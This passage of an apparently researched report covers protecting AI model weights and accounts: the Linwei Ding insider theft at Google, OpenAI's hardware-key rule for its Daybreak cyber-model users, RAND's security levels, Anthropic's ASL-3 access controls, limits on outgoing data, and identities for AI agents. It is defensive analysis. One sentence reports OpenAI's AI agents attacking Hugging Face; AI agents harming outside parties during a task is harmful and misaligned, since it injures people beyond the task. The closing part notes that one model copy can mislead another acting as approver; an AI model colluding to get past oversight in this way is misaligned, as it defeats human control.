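**Proof of the user.** Google required a second factor on every employee's work account. This could have stopped an outsider with Ding's password, but Ding was signing in as himself. A better second factor would only have confirmed his identity more reliably. Requiring him to touch a security key before each sensitive action would have slowed him down slightly but not stopped him, since he would have used his own key.

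Google identified and authenticated each device before letting it use the corporate network. Ding worked on a Google-issued laptop. A device check can keep an employee from opening internal files on a home computer, but it doesn't control what a trusted laptop sends out. Google's control of the laptop did help once the company knew about the theft, because it could lock the machine remotely.

Prosecutors alleged that Google restricted the trade secrets to employees whose duties related to them, while the defence put the number of people with access at 160,000. These claims seem to conflict unless the two sides meant different documents, and the verdict does not resolve the question. If the defence was right about even some of the files, the policy did very little to limit who could steal those files.

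A narrower policy might also have limited what Ding took. According to the indictment, his duties included software for graphics processors, which Google buys from another company, but three of the seven categories concerned chips that Google designs itself. He worked on a platform that served both, so he may have needed all of this material, but prosecutors do not say how much of it he used in his work. An access rule can keep an engineer from files he has no use for, but he can still copy the files he has to read for his work.

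**Logging.** Google recorded employees' activity on its network, including file transfers to outside storage, and a separate system monitored certain transfers for data loss. The records of Ding's uploads must have survived, because Google found the uploads when it searched his history. For 19 months Google had no reason to look, until it learned of a public presentation in Beijing. Prosecutors don't describe any alert about the original uploads.

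Such alerts are hard to design for a large workforce. If an automated monitor wrongly flagged one employee in a thousand each day, it would produce 160 false alarms a day among 160,000 people. Investigators would probably clear most of them quickly, perhaps by accepting a plausible explanation. Among 100 people with privileged weight access, the same monitor would produce one false alarm every ten days, so investigators would have time to examine each one properly.

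### The badge in the office

Google also collected badge scans, sign-in records and the network addresses that staff connected from, to detect when an employee seemed to be in two places. If someone's badge opened a door in one location while their account connected from another, the system would produce an "Impossible Location Signal" and notify the security team. Google automatically limited network access for employees travelling to China, according to the US Department of Justice, but the indictment does not say whether those limits affected the upload of 2 December.

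The colleague who scanned Ding's badge told Google that Ding had asked for the scans so he would appear to be working in the office. Prosecutors said at trial that the colleague was a former intern of Ding's, Bloomberg Government reported. One of the scans was on the day Ding answered the investigator's questions. Anyone who checked only the badge record would have concluded that Ding was in the building.

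The false scans could have exposed Ding if he had connected from a Chinese network address on one of those days, because the system was meant to detect that kind of conflict between the two records. Prosecutors do not say that he connected from such an address, or that the alert ever went off. Google established what had happened by watching video from the building's entrance.

A badge reader detects a badge, whoever is carrying it. Most security keys also work for whoever holds them, so a colleague with Ding's key and password could also have signed in for him. Even a key that checks a fingerprint would show only that Ding was present when he signed in, not where he was an hour later.

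Even a perfect record of Ding's location would have revealed little about the main theft, because the uploads began five months before the first trip to China mentioned in the indictment. A sign-in system cannot distinguish an engineer preparing for a meeting from one starting a rival company if each opens design documents about his own field on his own laptop. An engineer's intentions may also change. Chhabria found no adequate evidence that Ding meant to benefit the Chinese government when he uploaded the files. Examining that question took a trial and two further hearings, with far more evidence than an access proxy has when it decides on a request.

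### Did strong authentication make any difference?

One can read the case as showing that strong authentication is irrelevant to insider theft. Ding passed the identity checks as himself and kept copying files for almost a year. Better sign-in technology would not have stopped him sooner, and a company that spent its whole security budget on keys and device certificates would be just as exposed to him.

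The other reading emphasizes what happened after 29 December. Google could look up one person's activity and find transfers more than a year old. The FBI searched Ding's home on 6 January 2024, the day before his flight, and a week later searched the personal accounts and found the files. If Google's staff had shared accounts, or if outsiders could easily have signed in as them, Ding might have blamed somebody else. According to press reports of the trial, his lawyers instead argued over secrecy and intent.

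The record supports the second reading, mostly where it concerns logs. Prosecutors do not say that sign-in records identified Ding. The files were in his own accounts, which would have been strong evidence against him even if Google had used passwords alone. Reliable identity checks made the logs easier to trust and probably removed one possible legal defence, though these documents don't show how much the checks contributed on their own. The controls did not prevent the theft, as the first reading holds, but they were not useless, since without them outsiders could have tried to steal the same files by impersonating anyone allowed to read them.

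Investigation is also less useful when model weights are stolen. Prosecutors tried to treat Ding's download in December 2023 as a further theft, and Chhabria objected that this was only "moving the stuff he already stole to a different medium". He was interpreting a statute, but the point also applies to security, because the loss was complete when the files reached an account that Google's security team did not control. Prosecution can deter the next thief, and perhaps a prison sentence of just under a year will, but it can't undo the copying. To stop someone in Ding's position, a control has to act before the transfer, for example by requiring a second person's approval or limiting how much data can leave.

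## OpenAI's hardware key requirement for users of its cyber models

Google and Cloudflare gave security keys to their employees. In 2026 OpenAI began requiring them for some of its customers, namely security researchers and other vetted users who want its models to help with hacking tasks that the ordinary versions refuse. These users send requests to a model on OpenAI's servers and receive answers, so the requirement does not control who can copy model weights. It also does not apply to OpenAI's employees, though FIDO Alliance reports that OpenAI separately uses YubiKeys to protect its own staff and infrastructure.

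### An account that support staff cannot restore

The requirement builds on Advanced Account Security, an optional setting for personal ChatGPT accounts that OpenAI launched on 30 April 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing Advanced Account Security* (2026) recommends it for journalists, dissidents, elected officials and others at increased risk of attack. The setting also covers Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, when used through the same login. Axios' *OpenAI gives users option to ditch passwords* (2026) reported that hackers were increasingly targeting AI accounts, and that in one case they had used a compromised account at an outside AI service to enter the internal systems of Vercel, a web hosting company.

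A user who turns the setting on must register at least two passkeys or security keys, one of which must work across devices. OpenAI then stops accepting her password and sign-in codes sent by email or text message. It also emails her when someone signs in to her account and shortens her sessions, though it does not publish their length.

OpenAI also turns off account recovery by email and text message, because an attacker who has taken over a user's inbox or phone number could use it to get in. Instead, the user receives recovery keys, which she has to store herself and can use only once each. After entering one, she has to wait 48 hours to finish recovering the account. According to OpenAI's help page *Advanced Account Security*, support staff can describe her options but cannot let her back in by resetting her password, changing her sign-in methods or removing the setting. If she loses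 all her sign-in methods and her recovery keys, she may lose the account for good.

This blocks the method that Clorox says an attacker used at its outsourced helpdesk, because staff have no power to help a caller even if they are persuaded. It also makes recovery harder for honest users who lose their keys. An employer can ask a locked-out engineer to prove her identity in person, but an online service with customers in many countries cannot easily do the same. The 48-hour wait gives the owner some time to notice a thief who has found a recovery key, but it could also leave a researcher who has lost her keys without her account for two days of an urgent investigation.

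Users can turn the setting off, which restores passwords and email recovery. OpenAI's help page says only that they "may be asked" to complete a secure sign-in first. If OpenAI doesn't always ask, someone who has taken over an open session could turn the setting off and weaken the account's security.

### One key for the laptop and one for the drawer

OpenAI and Yubico offer users a pair of security keys at a reduced price. The YubiKey C Nano is small enough to stay in a laptop's port, like the keys most of Google's staff received. The YubiKey C NFC is the backup and also works with a phone, either plugged in or held against it. Cloudflare gives its employees a similar pair.

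The backup key is more important for OpenAI's customers than it was for Google's staff, who could get a replacement from a support desk. A key that stays in a laptop is lost if the laptop is, so the backup has to be kept somewhere else. Yubico, which sells the keys, supplies the two without support for one-time passcodes, which OpenAI says reduces the number of fallback ways to sign in.

At first the offer covered the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Economic Area. Yubico (2026) announced on 1 September that it was extending the offer to ten more countries, including Japan, Mexico and Egypt. Users don't have to buy these particular keys, because Advanced Account Security accepts any compatible security key and passkeys stored in software.

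### From any passkey to a physical key

OpenAI made the setting compulsory for individual members of Trusted Access for Cyber, now called Daybreak, a programme that gives vetted users more permissive models for defensive security work. In an example from OpenAI, a user asks for a working exploit of a publicly known flaw to check that a fix works. The default model may refuse or flag the chat, but with trusted access the model may write the exploit for her to test on systems she is authorised to use.

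The requirement came in stages:

| Date in 2026 | What changed |
|---|---|
| 30 April | Any eligible user can turn on Advanced Account Security |
| 1 June | Individual members must turn it on to use the most permissive cyber models |
| July | OpenAI announces that they will also need a hardware-backed passkey |
| 1 September | Original deadline for the hardware-backed passkey |
| 1 October | Later deadline for existing individual members |

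In June, members could apparently comply without buying anything, because the launch post required only Advanced Account Security, which accepted software passkeys. Hardware became compulsory only in the second stage. Some coverage gave a different impression. Help Net Security's *OpenAI requires stronger authentication for users of its most powerful AI models* carried a Yubico statement from the start of June that described protection "like hardware-backed passkeys" as no longer optional.

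On 13 July, Mitchell (2026) reported in the trade press article *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for cyber access* that members without a hardware-backed passkey would return to default model access on 1 September. They would keep their ChatGPT accounts but lose the extra help with security work.

Yubico announced on 1 September that the requirement had taken effect for "all" members. "All" was too broad, because organisations follow separate rules, and the date may also have been too early for many individuals. In August, OpenAI's help page gave individual members until 1 September, but a later version gives existing ones until 1 October. OpenAI does not explain the change. It may have applied the requirement to new applicants first or postponed it for everyone.

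OpenAI now requires at least one physical security key with current FIDO2 certification and a non-exportable private key. The security key must also provide attestation at registration, so that OpenAI can verify the key's model and refuse passkeys stored in a phone or password manager. At least two models on the market, TrustKey's T110 and T120, do not qualify.

### What the hardware adds

Software passkeys already resist phishing, so the main extra protection is against an attacker who copies a synced passkey from a member's password manager.

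Requiring hardware keys should also make accounts harder to sell. Yubico argues that the rule disrupts criminals who create, verify and resell accounts. This is plausible, since a verified account is valuable to someone who could not pass the identity check. A dishonest member could share access online with a synced passkey, but with a hardware key would have to hand over the device or find another way to let the buyer in.

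She may have a software passkey, because members can keep those for sign-in alongside the hardware key. An attacker who copied one could presumably sign in too. OpenAI asks members to choose, in a separate step, the hardware keys they will "use for Daybreak", which suggests that it may request one of those keys before granting the extra access, but it does not explain when. If it only checks that a hardware key is registered, the account is no better protected against copying than its weakest passkey.

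The key also can't correct a mistake in the identity check. During the summer OpenAI found a fault in its verification process and removed access from the affected individual accounts. It apologised and invited the owners to apply again, but didn't promise to restore access.

A similar procedure applies to a member who turns off Advanced Account Security or no longer has a qualifying key on her account. She can lose her approval, and to regain it she has to fix the account, verify her identity again and pass a new review. This gives her a strong reason to keep a spare key. It also limits what an attacker gains by turning the setting off, since the account could then lose the access he probably wanted.

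The rule is hard to evade because OpenAI's own servers decide which requests get the permissive treatment. But some honest users may have trouble complying, because Advanced Account Security is unavailable on accounts that a company manages or that belong to a company's verified web domain. Individual Daybreak users who belong to a ChatGPT Business workspace are still subject to the rule, so OpenAI tells those who receive a reminder but cannot turn on the setting to contact support.

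### A different rule for organisations

At the launch in April, OpenAI let organisations comply by attesting that their own single sign-on used phishing-resistant authentication. An organisation whose staff already used security keys therefore didn't need to give them a second set of credentials. This avoided the problem at the German IT company, where employees had to switch between two sign-in methods.

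OpenAI checks the model of an individual's key when she registers it, but an organisation's attestation is the customer's own statement. An organisation that has forgotten about a passcode fallback in its sign-in system might attest in good faith and be wrong, and OpenAI does not describe any technical test that would reveal the mistake.

The difference matters because organisations can get more powerful tools than individuals. Daybreak has two tiers. Blue reduces refusals on some general-purpose models, and Red adds specialised models such as GPT-5.6 Cyber. Individuals can apply only for Blue, although a few may have Red as an exception. OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* requires companies with Red access to enforce single sign-on but contains no instruction to use hardware keys. OpenAI's strictest published key requirement therefore applies to individuals, most of whom cannot get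 its most capable cyber models.

OpenAI also verifies these organisations and checks whether they are suitable before granting access. Red and GPT-6 Cyber, the newest specialised model, need separate approval. A company can lock down its employees' laptops and withdraw access when they leave, which OpenAI can't do for an individual. The lighter key requirement may therefore be reasonable, but it depends on how well each customer runs its own systems.

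### Forrester's objection

In *OpenAI Makes Hardware Passkeys Mandatory For Its Highest-End Cyber Model*, the research firm Forrester questioned whether a hardware key can protect programs that call a model. In its view, automation fails if someone has to touch the key for every call, but if one touch at the start is enough, an attacker can skip it by stealing whatever credential the program uses afterwards.

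Suppose a security team has a model check each of the 200 code changes its company makes in a day. Under the first arrangement, someone would have to touch a key 200 times, including at night, and the team would soon look for a workaround. Under the second, the program stores an API key, a secret it sends with each request to identify the customer's project. Anyone who copies that secret can send requests too.

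OpenAI chose the second arrangement. Its onboarding guide allows approved "users or services" to call models with a project's API key, and recommends the command-line version of Codex for approved automation. That version can run without a person present, using an API key or, as OpenAI explains to developers, a saved sign-in. Because OpenAI does not require a touch of the hardware key for each request, automation works, but theft remains possible, as Forrester points out.

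This weakness is not unique to OpenAI's case, although Forrester says it is. CircleCI's attacker also used a stolen session, and Cloudflare's intruders used credentials that belonged to programs.

OpenAI reduces the risk in several ways:

- Each API key belongs to one project, and only an owner of the organisation can enable Daybreak for that project. A key stolen from another project does not give the extra access.
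- GPT-6 Cyber by default accepts API requests only from network addresses on an approved list. A thief who copies a key to his own computer should be refused, though malware on the customer's network could still use it.
- For people who sign in to ChatGPT or Codex, Advanced Account Security shortens the sessions and lets them end any session they don't recognise.

The network check is the best answer to Forrester because it makes the secret useless in most other places without anyone having to do anything. OpenAI's guide describes it as a default only for GPT-6 Cyber, so a thief with an API key for a Blue project, or for one that uses GPT-5.6 Cyber, may not face it. Users and programs also have to turn on Daybreak explicitly for many requests, but that gives little protection against theft because a thief can include the same setting in his requests.

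Short-lived workload identities would also help, but the onboarding guide instead tells customers to keep their project credentials secure and limited to internal use. Cloudflare's experience suggests that a large customer will eventually forget one of these credentials.

Forrester also warned that customers have to pay for the keys and replace lost ones, that some phones lack a suitable port, and that people with limited dexterity or vision may find the keys hard to use. It compared them to RSA's SecurID tokens because both have to be shipped and replaced. The comparison is fair for those costs, but Yubico holds no central copy of the keys' secrets, so a thief could not steal them from Yubico as intruders did from RSA.

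Forrester also worried that the rule would exclude people in countries where hardware keys are hard to buy. The wider sale of the Yubico bundle reduces that problem but doesn't solve it. Some of the exclusion is deliberate. OpenAI tightened its restrictions on high-risk countries when it announced the hardware rule, according to Yubico's *OpenAI mandates hardware-backed passkeys for Trusted Access Cyber members*.

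Forrester suggested a more convenient alternative that uses software passkeys bound to one device, with a secure way to synchronise them and continuous checks on account use. The checks could help against stolen sessions, which the hardware rule does little to prevent. But a passkey that a password manager synchronises is no longer bound to one device, so the proposal would give up the protection against copying.

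### No figures on compliance

OpenAI does not appear to have published support figures or the number of members who met the deadline, returned to default access, or locked themselves out. The later deadline could mean that many members were not ready, but OpenAI might equally have had trouble with its own checks or with the supply of keys. So although the requirement is good evidence of what an AI developer is willing to demand, it provides almost no evidence of how people respond.

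Even good compliance figures would need careful interpretation. The members chose to apply, and they get a more useful model in return for the extra step. Most of them probably work in security and already understand what the keys are for. Members who dislike the requirement can go back to an ordinary account, whereas employees who refuse a security key may be unable to do their jobs. If reluctant members left, the compliance rate among the rest would rise, so OpenAI would also have to count the people who left.

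OpenAI writes in *Request Daybreak Access*, its application form for organisations, that its vetting measures "are not expected to prevent all potential misuse". A hardware key can keep a stranger out of a vetted member's account, but it can't stop the member from using the model for an attack.

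## Access to model weights at AI developers

OpenAI's hardware key rule applies to customers, not to the staff and programs that can copy model weights. The usual reference on protecting weights is *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the research organisation RAND (2024). The report draws on interviews with 32 experts, mostly from AI companies, government and the security industry. It lists 38 methods a thief could use to get at weights and describes five levels of security.

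### RAND's five security levels

Each security level (SL) should stop stronger attackers than the level below it. SL1 should stop an amateur who spends a few days and up to $1,000. SL3 should stop ten experienced criminals with $1 million, or one of the company's own employees. SL5 should stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states, which could assign 1,000 specialists and spend up to $1 billion on a single theft.

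The levels are cumulative, so SL3 includes everything in SL1 and SL2. RAND also covers subjects such as building guards and software suppliers, but these are its main requirements for access:

| Level | Sign-in | Devices | People with access | Second person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Password and a second factor, usually a text message or app code | Recent models, updated within two weeks | Relevant groups of staff | Not required |
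| SL2 | Security key, with a new touch after a short gap such as 60 seconds | Updated within seven days; weights stay on servers | Relevant staff, including the whole development team | Not required |
| SL3 | Permissions expire and need renewal | Critical updates within two days, or no access | 100 may run their own code with limited output, 50 may use an isolated network, 20 may make copies | Two people approve changes to sensitive code; several, including an executive, approve each full copy |
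| SL4 | Long random passwords and keys | Stripped-down machines that run only approved programs | No new limit | Changes to the code that handles weights wait about 24 hours so that others can object |
| SL5 | No recovery of a lost key | Weekly inspections; radios and ports physically removed | No new limit | Nobody works on the system alone; several people approve any data that leaves the isolated network |

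RAND includes security keys at SL2, so it considers them close to the minimum. A company at SL2 may still let its whole development team access the weights and make more copies on its servers, and RAND does not expect such a company to stop insiders. Staff would notice the biggest change at SL3, where far fewer people could copy the weights and even authorised researchers could read a copy directly only on an isolated network.

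RAND calls the levels rough benchmarks rather than a standard. Its experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the rest. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or unworkable. The limits of 100, 50 and 20 people are therefore judgements on a disputed question, and nobody has tested whether 100 is much safer than 200.

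RAND asks for zero trust at every level up to SL4, but at SL2 it also tells remote staff to use a VPN for sensitive work. Google spent years trying to make its VPN unnecessary. A developer can combine zero trust with a VPN, provided that connecting to the VPN doesn't by itself grant access to anything.

### What a good sign-in leaves open

RAND classes only four of its 38 methods as compromised credentials: deceiving staff, guessing passwords, using exposed credentials, and extending access that an intruder already has. The other 34 include bribery, software flaws, tampered equipment, listening devices and forgotten copies of the weights. On a simple count, sign-in controls do not address about nine-tenths of the list.

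The count is rough. It may be too high, since a security key does little to stop an intruder who is already inside from gaining more access. It may also be too low, because a company that stops accepting passcodes removes a less secure way of signing in, which RAND lists under a different heading.

The methods also differ in how well they work. RAND's experts gave an amateur a 40% to 60% chance of advancing towards the weights of an average technology company by deceiving its staff, and a well-organised criminal group more than 80%. For bribery, they gave the amateur at most 20% and the criminal group 60% to 80%. These figures are rounded judgements about a company at SL1, which would typically still use passcodes. They suggest that security keys are more valuable than four out of 38 implies, because they block one of a weak attacker's best options, although a stronger attacker can bribe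 someone who has a key.

### Preparing for SL5

RAND concluded in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5, partly because some of the necessary hardware did not exist. Later work has mostly dealt with preparations that take years. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, by Sella Nevo, proposes that the US government develop the tools and build secure data centres, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. Nevo, the RAND report's first author, wants developers to be able to reach SL5 quickly if they have to, even if they don't deploy every tool at once.

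Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published a more detailed plan, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), in May. The June update has 43 controls and a target date of 2028 or 2029. It concentrates on buildings, hardware and staff, because a company has to plan for those long in advance. A separate page, *Security Architecture*, calls for a physical limit on how fast data can leave the enclosures that hold weights, so that the limit still works if every other measure fails.

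Some of the companies that would have to apply such a standard are taking part in the work. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes a group of more than 50 participants, including decision-makers from AI developers, chip suppliers and data centre operators. The US government has also begun to write guidance. In August 2026, NIST published a draft on data centres used to train and run AI models, according to the legal alert *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026).

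None of this is evidence that a developer has reached SL5. It also says little about how researchers would put up with working there.

### What developers have published

A developer has to keep its model weights on systems that are in use. OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* points out that customers need servers that run the model, and that researchers need the weights on the systems where they train new models. Attackers can try to steal any credential that gives access to those systems.

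OpenAI's *Securing research infrastructure for advanced AI* (2024) describes an internal service called AccessManager. When an employee looks for a resource she needs, GPT-4 suggests a role that covers it, so that she doesn't have to request a broader one. People check the suggestion, and some roles need approval from more than one person. This is a sensible use of a language model, since employees often request too much access only because they can't find a narrower role.

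The trade publication Maginative's *OpenAI Shares Insights on How It's Securing AI Research Infrastructure* lists OpenAI's extra controls on unreleased weights. More than one person has to approve access, and OpenAI restricts outgoing network traffic and uses detection methods that it does not disclose.

Anthropic gave a fuller account in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under a set of protections called AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) says that an employee who needs access to weights has to do the following:

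1. She authenticates with a physical security key.
2. She gives a reason for the request.
3. A second person authorises it at that time.
4. Her permission expires automatically after a limited period.

This two-party authorisation is much stricter than what Google required of its staff at sign-in. Anthropic also restricts which programs can run on employees' devices, limits the flow of data out of the systems that hold weights, and requires extra reviews of some code changes.

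The companies wrote these descriptions themselves, and describing a current practice does not commit them to maintaining it. When Anthropic wrote the report, its policy committed it to protecting ASL-3 weights against most attackers, but excluded states that specifically target Anthropic and what it called sophisticated insiders, defined as people who have, or can request, access to systems that process weights. Anthropic therefore did not commit to stopping theft by the employees who use the two-party system. The system probably makes theft harder for them, but Anthropic claimed less for ASL-3 than RAND asks of SL3, which is supposed to withstand insiders.

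Nevo thought other developers' commitments looked weaker. Google DeepMind planned, in version 2.0 of its framework, to apply SL2 to models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties. RAND's benchmark for SL2 includes security keys but not two-party authorisation. Nevo also criticised OpenAI's framework for committing to no concrete security measures, even for models that raise the risk of biological or chemical terrorism. He was judging both companies against a scale he helped design. A public commitment is only a minimum, and a company may do much more in practice, though outsiders can't rely on that.

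Outside verification is the rarest kind of evidence. OpenAI's *Paris summit update on voluntary commitments* (2025) mentions internal and external attempts to break in but gives no results. Anthropic reports that outside auditors reviewed an early design of its ASL-3 controls and made important suggestions, but it does not say what they were. Anthropic also holds general security certificates, such as ISO 27001, which show that a company manages its security systematically but not whether a researcher could leave with the weights.

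In 2025 Anthropic said it still planned to reduce the number of exceptions to its controls and bypasses around them, and to track how quickly it resolved them. It does not report how many exceptions and bypasses there were, how many people could request access to weights, or how long they waited for approval. Those figures would help outsiders judge whether staff had accepted the system or were avoiding it.

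The most recent evidence on the burden of such controls comes from OpenAI. In July 2026 its AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI immediately paused the use of its most advanced models in research clusters for any run that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It restored limited code execution fairly quickly, then examined the affected workloads one at a time. In August OpenAI wrote that its stricter standards for research environments had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

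Google mostly worked in the opposite order during its network migration, finding out what would break before it changed anything. OpenAI was responding to an attack and couldn't realistically have spent years on simulation. Still, its account gives reason to doubt that strict controls on research will be as painless as security keys were for Google's staff.

### One researcher's day

The following design combines ideas from RAND and Anthropic with the controls that worked at Google. It is a thought experiment, and the times and numbers of requests are illustrative.

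At nine o'clock a researcher opens a laptop that her employer manages and touches her security key to sign in. The gateway checks her identity and the laptop's trust tier, and her session is bound to the laptop. The session expires over lunch, so she touches the key again at one o'clock.

A researcher runs 30 experiments during the day through a service that holds the model's weights and never sends them to her. She submits inputs and receives the model's outputs. To train a variant, she sends the service information about the errors in those outputs, and the service calculates how to adjust the model. She doesn't need to touch her security key again for any of this.

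**Direct reading.** Twice in the afternoon she needs to run her own code on the weights to find a fault. Each time she touches her security key and gives a reason, and the system grants her access for an hour. Her code runs on a server that limits how much data can leave, so she can study the weights without copying them to her laptop.

A researcher asks for a model to be copied to another data centre, touching her security key to submit the request. A colleague on another team sees which model it is, where the copy will go and why, and approves the request with his own key. The system then transfers the copy, so the researcher never handles the file.

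Most of the convenience comes from the service for ordinary experiments. Without it, she might have to prove her presence dozens of times. For SL2, RAND suggests requiring a new touch for any sensitive action more than about 60 seconds after the last touch. Someone who did one such action every five minutes would touch her key 96 times in eight hours. At three seconds each, the touches would take less than five minutes in total, but they would interrupt her work all day.

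The service is hard to build well. RAND warns that a function that returns a single weight is unsafe, because a program can call it repeatedly until it has them all. Much of the software that researchers use to debug models and study their inner workings needs full access to the weights, so it would not work through such a service. To keep staff from working around the service, a developer should convert that software first or give the people who depend on it a good server where they can read the weights directly.

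This design is more lenient than Anthropic's, which requires a second person for any access to weights. RAND would also want an executive to approve each full copy. A developer that feared theft by its own researchers might choose the stricter rules, but it would then need enough people to carry them out.

### Why approvals are harder than touches

Touching a security key five times, at three seconds each, takes the researcher 15 seconds. If the approval takes 30 minutes, it takes up to 120 times as much of the researcher's time as the touches. Over 220 working days, five touches a day would add up to 55 minutes, and one such approval a day would add up to 110 hours.

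She can do other things while she waits. But unlike a touch of the key, which she can do alone, an approval depends on when a colleague reads his messages. The studies of security keys measured how quickly people sign in and how they felt about a device they could operate alone. They contain almost no information about how people behave when they must wait for someone else's approval to continue working. Anthropic wrote that its new rules for code changes did not significantly reduce engineering speed. This is encouraging, but Anthropic published no measurements and made no such claim about approvals for access to weights.

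Approvers also need enough time to review each request. Suppose that 100 researchers each make two requests a day to read weights directly, and that a careful review takes five minutes. The reviews would take almost 17 hours a day, more than two people's working days. If only copying needs approval, and 20 people each request one copy a month, there is about one request per working day. An approver with one request a day can ask what the copy is for, but one with 200 will probably start clicking "approve" without reading, and the reviews will then delay work without adding much protection.

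A slow approval process could make theft easier, because a researcher who has waited half a day for a copy may keep it after she has finished, in case she needs it again. RAND lists extra, less secure copies among its 38 methods. Copies should therefore be deleted on a set date unless someone renews them. A rota of approvers should cover nights and different time zones. A list of exceptions that staff can grant themselves, as Google used during its network migration, would defeat the purpose of requiring approval.

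Two-party authorisation also depends on the second person being independent. The colleague who scanned Linwei Ding's badge as a favour might have approved a request as a favour too. Choosing the approver from another team makes this less likely. If the system shows the model's name and destination, the approver also does not have to trust the researcher's description.

### Limits on outgoing data

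The controls described so far are meant to identify the wrong person or request. A limit on outgoing data works even if they all fail, because a thief with a genuine key and approval still has to move a very large file out.

A thief copying S bytes of model weights over a connection limited to r bytes a second needs S/r seconds. At 10 megabytes a second, copying a 1-terabyte model takes 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours, which gives the security team more than a day to notice the transfer and stop it. At a gigabyte a second, the same copy would take less than 17 minutes.

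The 28-hour figure overstates the protection, because a thief may not need the whole file. Models can still work well when their weights are stored at lower precision, and RAND suggests that even a quarter of some models might provide dangerous capabilities. It recommends assuming that the effective size is at most a tenth of the real one. At 10 megabytes a second, a thief could steal that tenth, 100 gigabytes, in less than three hours.

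A developer can calculate the transfer limit from its security team's response time. If the team might need 72 hours over a long weekend, the limit for those 100 gigabytes has to be below about 390 kilobytes a second.

A patient thief could stay under a limit on transfer speed by copying the weights slowly. Ding uploaded files over almost a year. RAND therefore also suggests limiting the total. At SL4, the data leaving a protected system in a year should not exceed about 5% of the size of the weights, and hardware should enforce this limit so that an intruder can't raise it by changing a setting. For a 1-terabyte model, the limit is 50 gigabytes a year, or an average of 1.6 kilobytes a second. That is roughly 260 words of plain text a second, which is ample for a research server but far too little for a data centre that serves millions of customers.

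This helps explain why RAND's experts disagreed so strongly about limits. Some considered them extremely useful and easy to live with, while others thought them ineffective and severely harmful to legitimate work, and both groups could be right about different systems.

For servers on which researchers run their own code, RAND suggests keeping total yearly output below 1% of the size of the weights. It also suggests a monthly quota of one gigabyte per researcher and a maximum of, for example, 50 accounts. If all 50 used their full quota, 600 gigabytes would leave the servers in a year, or 60% of a 1-terabyte model. These limits are compatible only if the model is far larger or there are far fewer researchers. A gigabyte a month is more than anyone needs for reading results on a screen, since RAND estimates that people take in about 100 bits a second, or some eight megabytes in a month of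 working days. Researchers mainly need the rest to move results into other programs.

In 2025, Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* described the company's limits on outbound data as preliminary. The company expected to tighten them until an intruder would find it very hard to remove the weights undetected, even from badly compromised systems. Setting the limits had also forced Anthropic to learn how data left its systems. Google learned similar things by logging its network traffic before its migration, and in both cases the knowledge was useful before the company blocked anything.

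Limits of this kind protect weights because weights are large, but they don't protect the methods researchers use to build a model. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) found that a valuable method may fit into a few lines of code or a brief conversation. It identified 44 ways to steal such knowledge, and its strictest security levels would restrict travel, remote work and ordinary communication between researchers. Staff would probably find those rules much harder to accept than a slow connection.

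### Programs that read weights with nobody present

Most reads of model weights involve no researcher. Servers that answer customers' requests load the weights when they start, and training runs save new versions day and night. If 2,000 servers restarted in a day, someone could touch a security key for each one in 100 minutes, at three seconds per touch, but it would be unclear what the touches proved.

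Such programs need a workload identity, a credential that identifies a running job instead of a person. A server might load a model like this:

1. An engineer changes the loading program and a second engineer approves the change. An automated system builds the program from the approved code and signs it.
2. The platform that runs the company's programs checks the signature and the condition of the machine, and then starts the program.
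3. The platform gives the program a credential that names the job and expires after, for example, an hour.
4. The weight store checks the credential and the access rules. This job may read this one model and nothing else.
5. The platform renews the credential while the job is running and stops when the job ends.

The credential expires by itself, so nobody has to remember to delete it. Cloudflare left four credentials in place after the Okta breach. If the weight store also requires the credential to come from the right machine, a stolen copy won't work on any other machine, even during the hour it is valid.

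Google described its own version of this arrangement, BeyondProd, in 2019. BeyondProd applies BeyondCorp's principle to programs, so Google doesn't trust a program just because it runs inside its data centres. Programs prove their identities to each other before they exchange data. Google also checks where a program's code came from, so that a program with access to sensitive data runs only code that staff have reviewed. When a program acts for a user, it can pass on a short-lived record of the user's request, and the next program can check that record before releasing any data.

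When a program reads the weights, the weak point becomes whoever can change that program. An engineer who can alter it on her own has privileged weight access. RAND therefore asks for two approvals for sensitive code at SL3, and at SL4 for a delay of about a day before a change takes effect. Anthropic similarly requires additional reviews of some changes and a cryptographic signature on each one. Two-party authorisation takes much less time per use here, because two engineers might spend an hour on a change that then governs thousands of automatic readings.

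Most of RAND's experts also wanted developers to use confidential computing, which keeps the weights encrypted until they reach a protected part of the processor. That part decrypts them only for approved code and releases only the model's answers, so an administrator with full control of the server could not simply read the weights from its memory. In 2024, RAND judged the technology promising but not yet ready for routine use on AI chips.

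### AI agents with a researcher's permissions

Like a person, an AI agent chooses its own steps, but like an ordinary program, it can run all night and make thousands of requests. If a researcher signs in with a touch of her security key at nine o'clock and lets an agent work in her session until five, that one touch covers everything the agent does. The touch proves that she was at her laptop at nine, but not that she wanted any particular request made, and the log will record all of the requests as hers.

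Asking her to touch the key for every request would be no more practical here than for the automated programs of OpenAI's customers.

It would be better to give the agent a workload identity of its own, linked to the researcher who started it. The system should let it do only what both of them may do:

allowed actions = researcher's permissions ∩ agent's permissions

A company can let a researcher read weights directly while limiting her agent to running experiments through an experiment service. The log records both identities, so an investigator can tell her actions from the agent's. The company can also withdraw the agent's permissions without stopping her work.

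This would hinder most research very little, because an agent can use the service for ordinary experiments as well as a person can. The agent could prepare a request to copy a model, but the researcher would have to confirm that specific request by touching a security key, and a second person would have to approve it. Because the key has no screen, the weight store should itself show both people the model and the destination, so that they don't have to rely on the agent's summary.

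The second approver should also be a person. Anthropic already uses Claude to help review routine code changes, mainly in less sensitive files, which seems reasonable because it leaves people more time for the important changes. But if one copy of a model requests access to weights and another copy approves the request, whatever misled the first could easily mislead the second.

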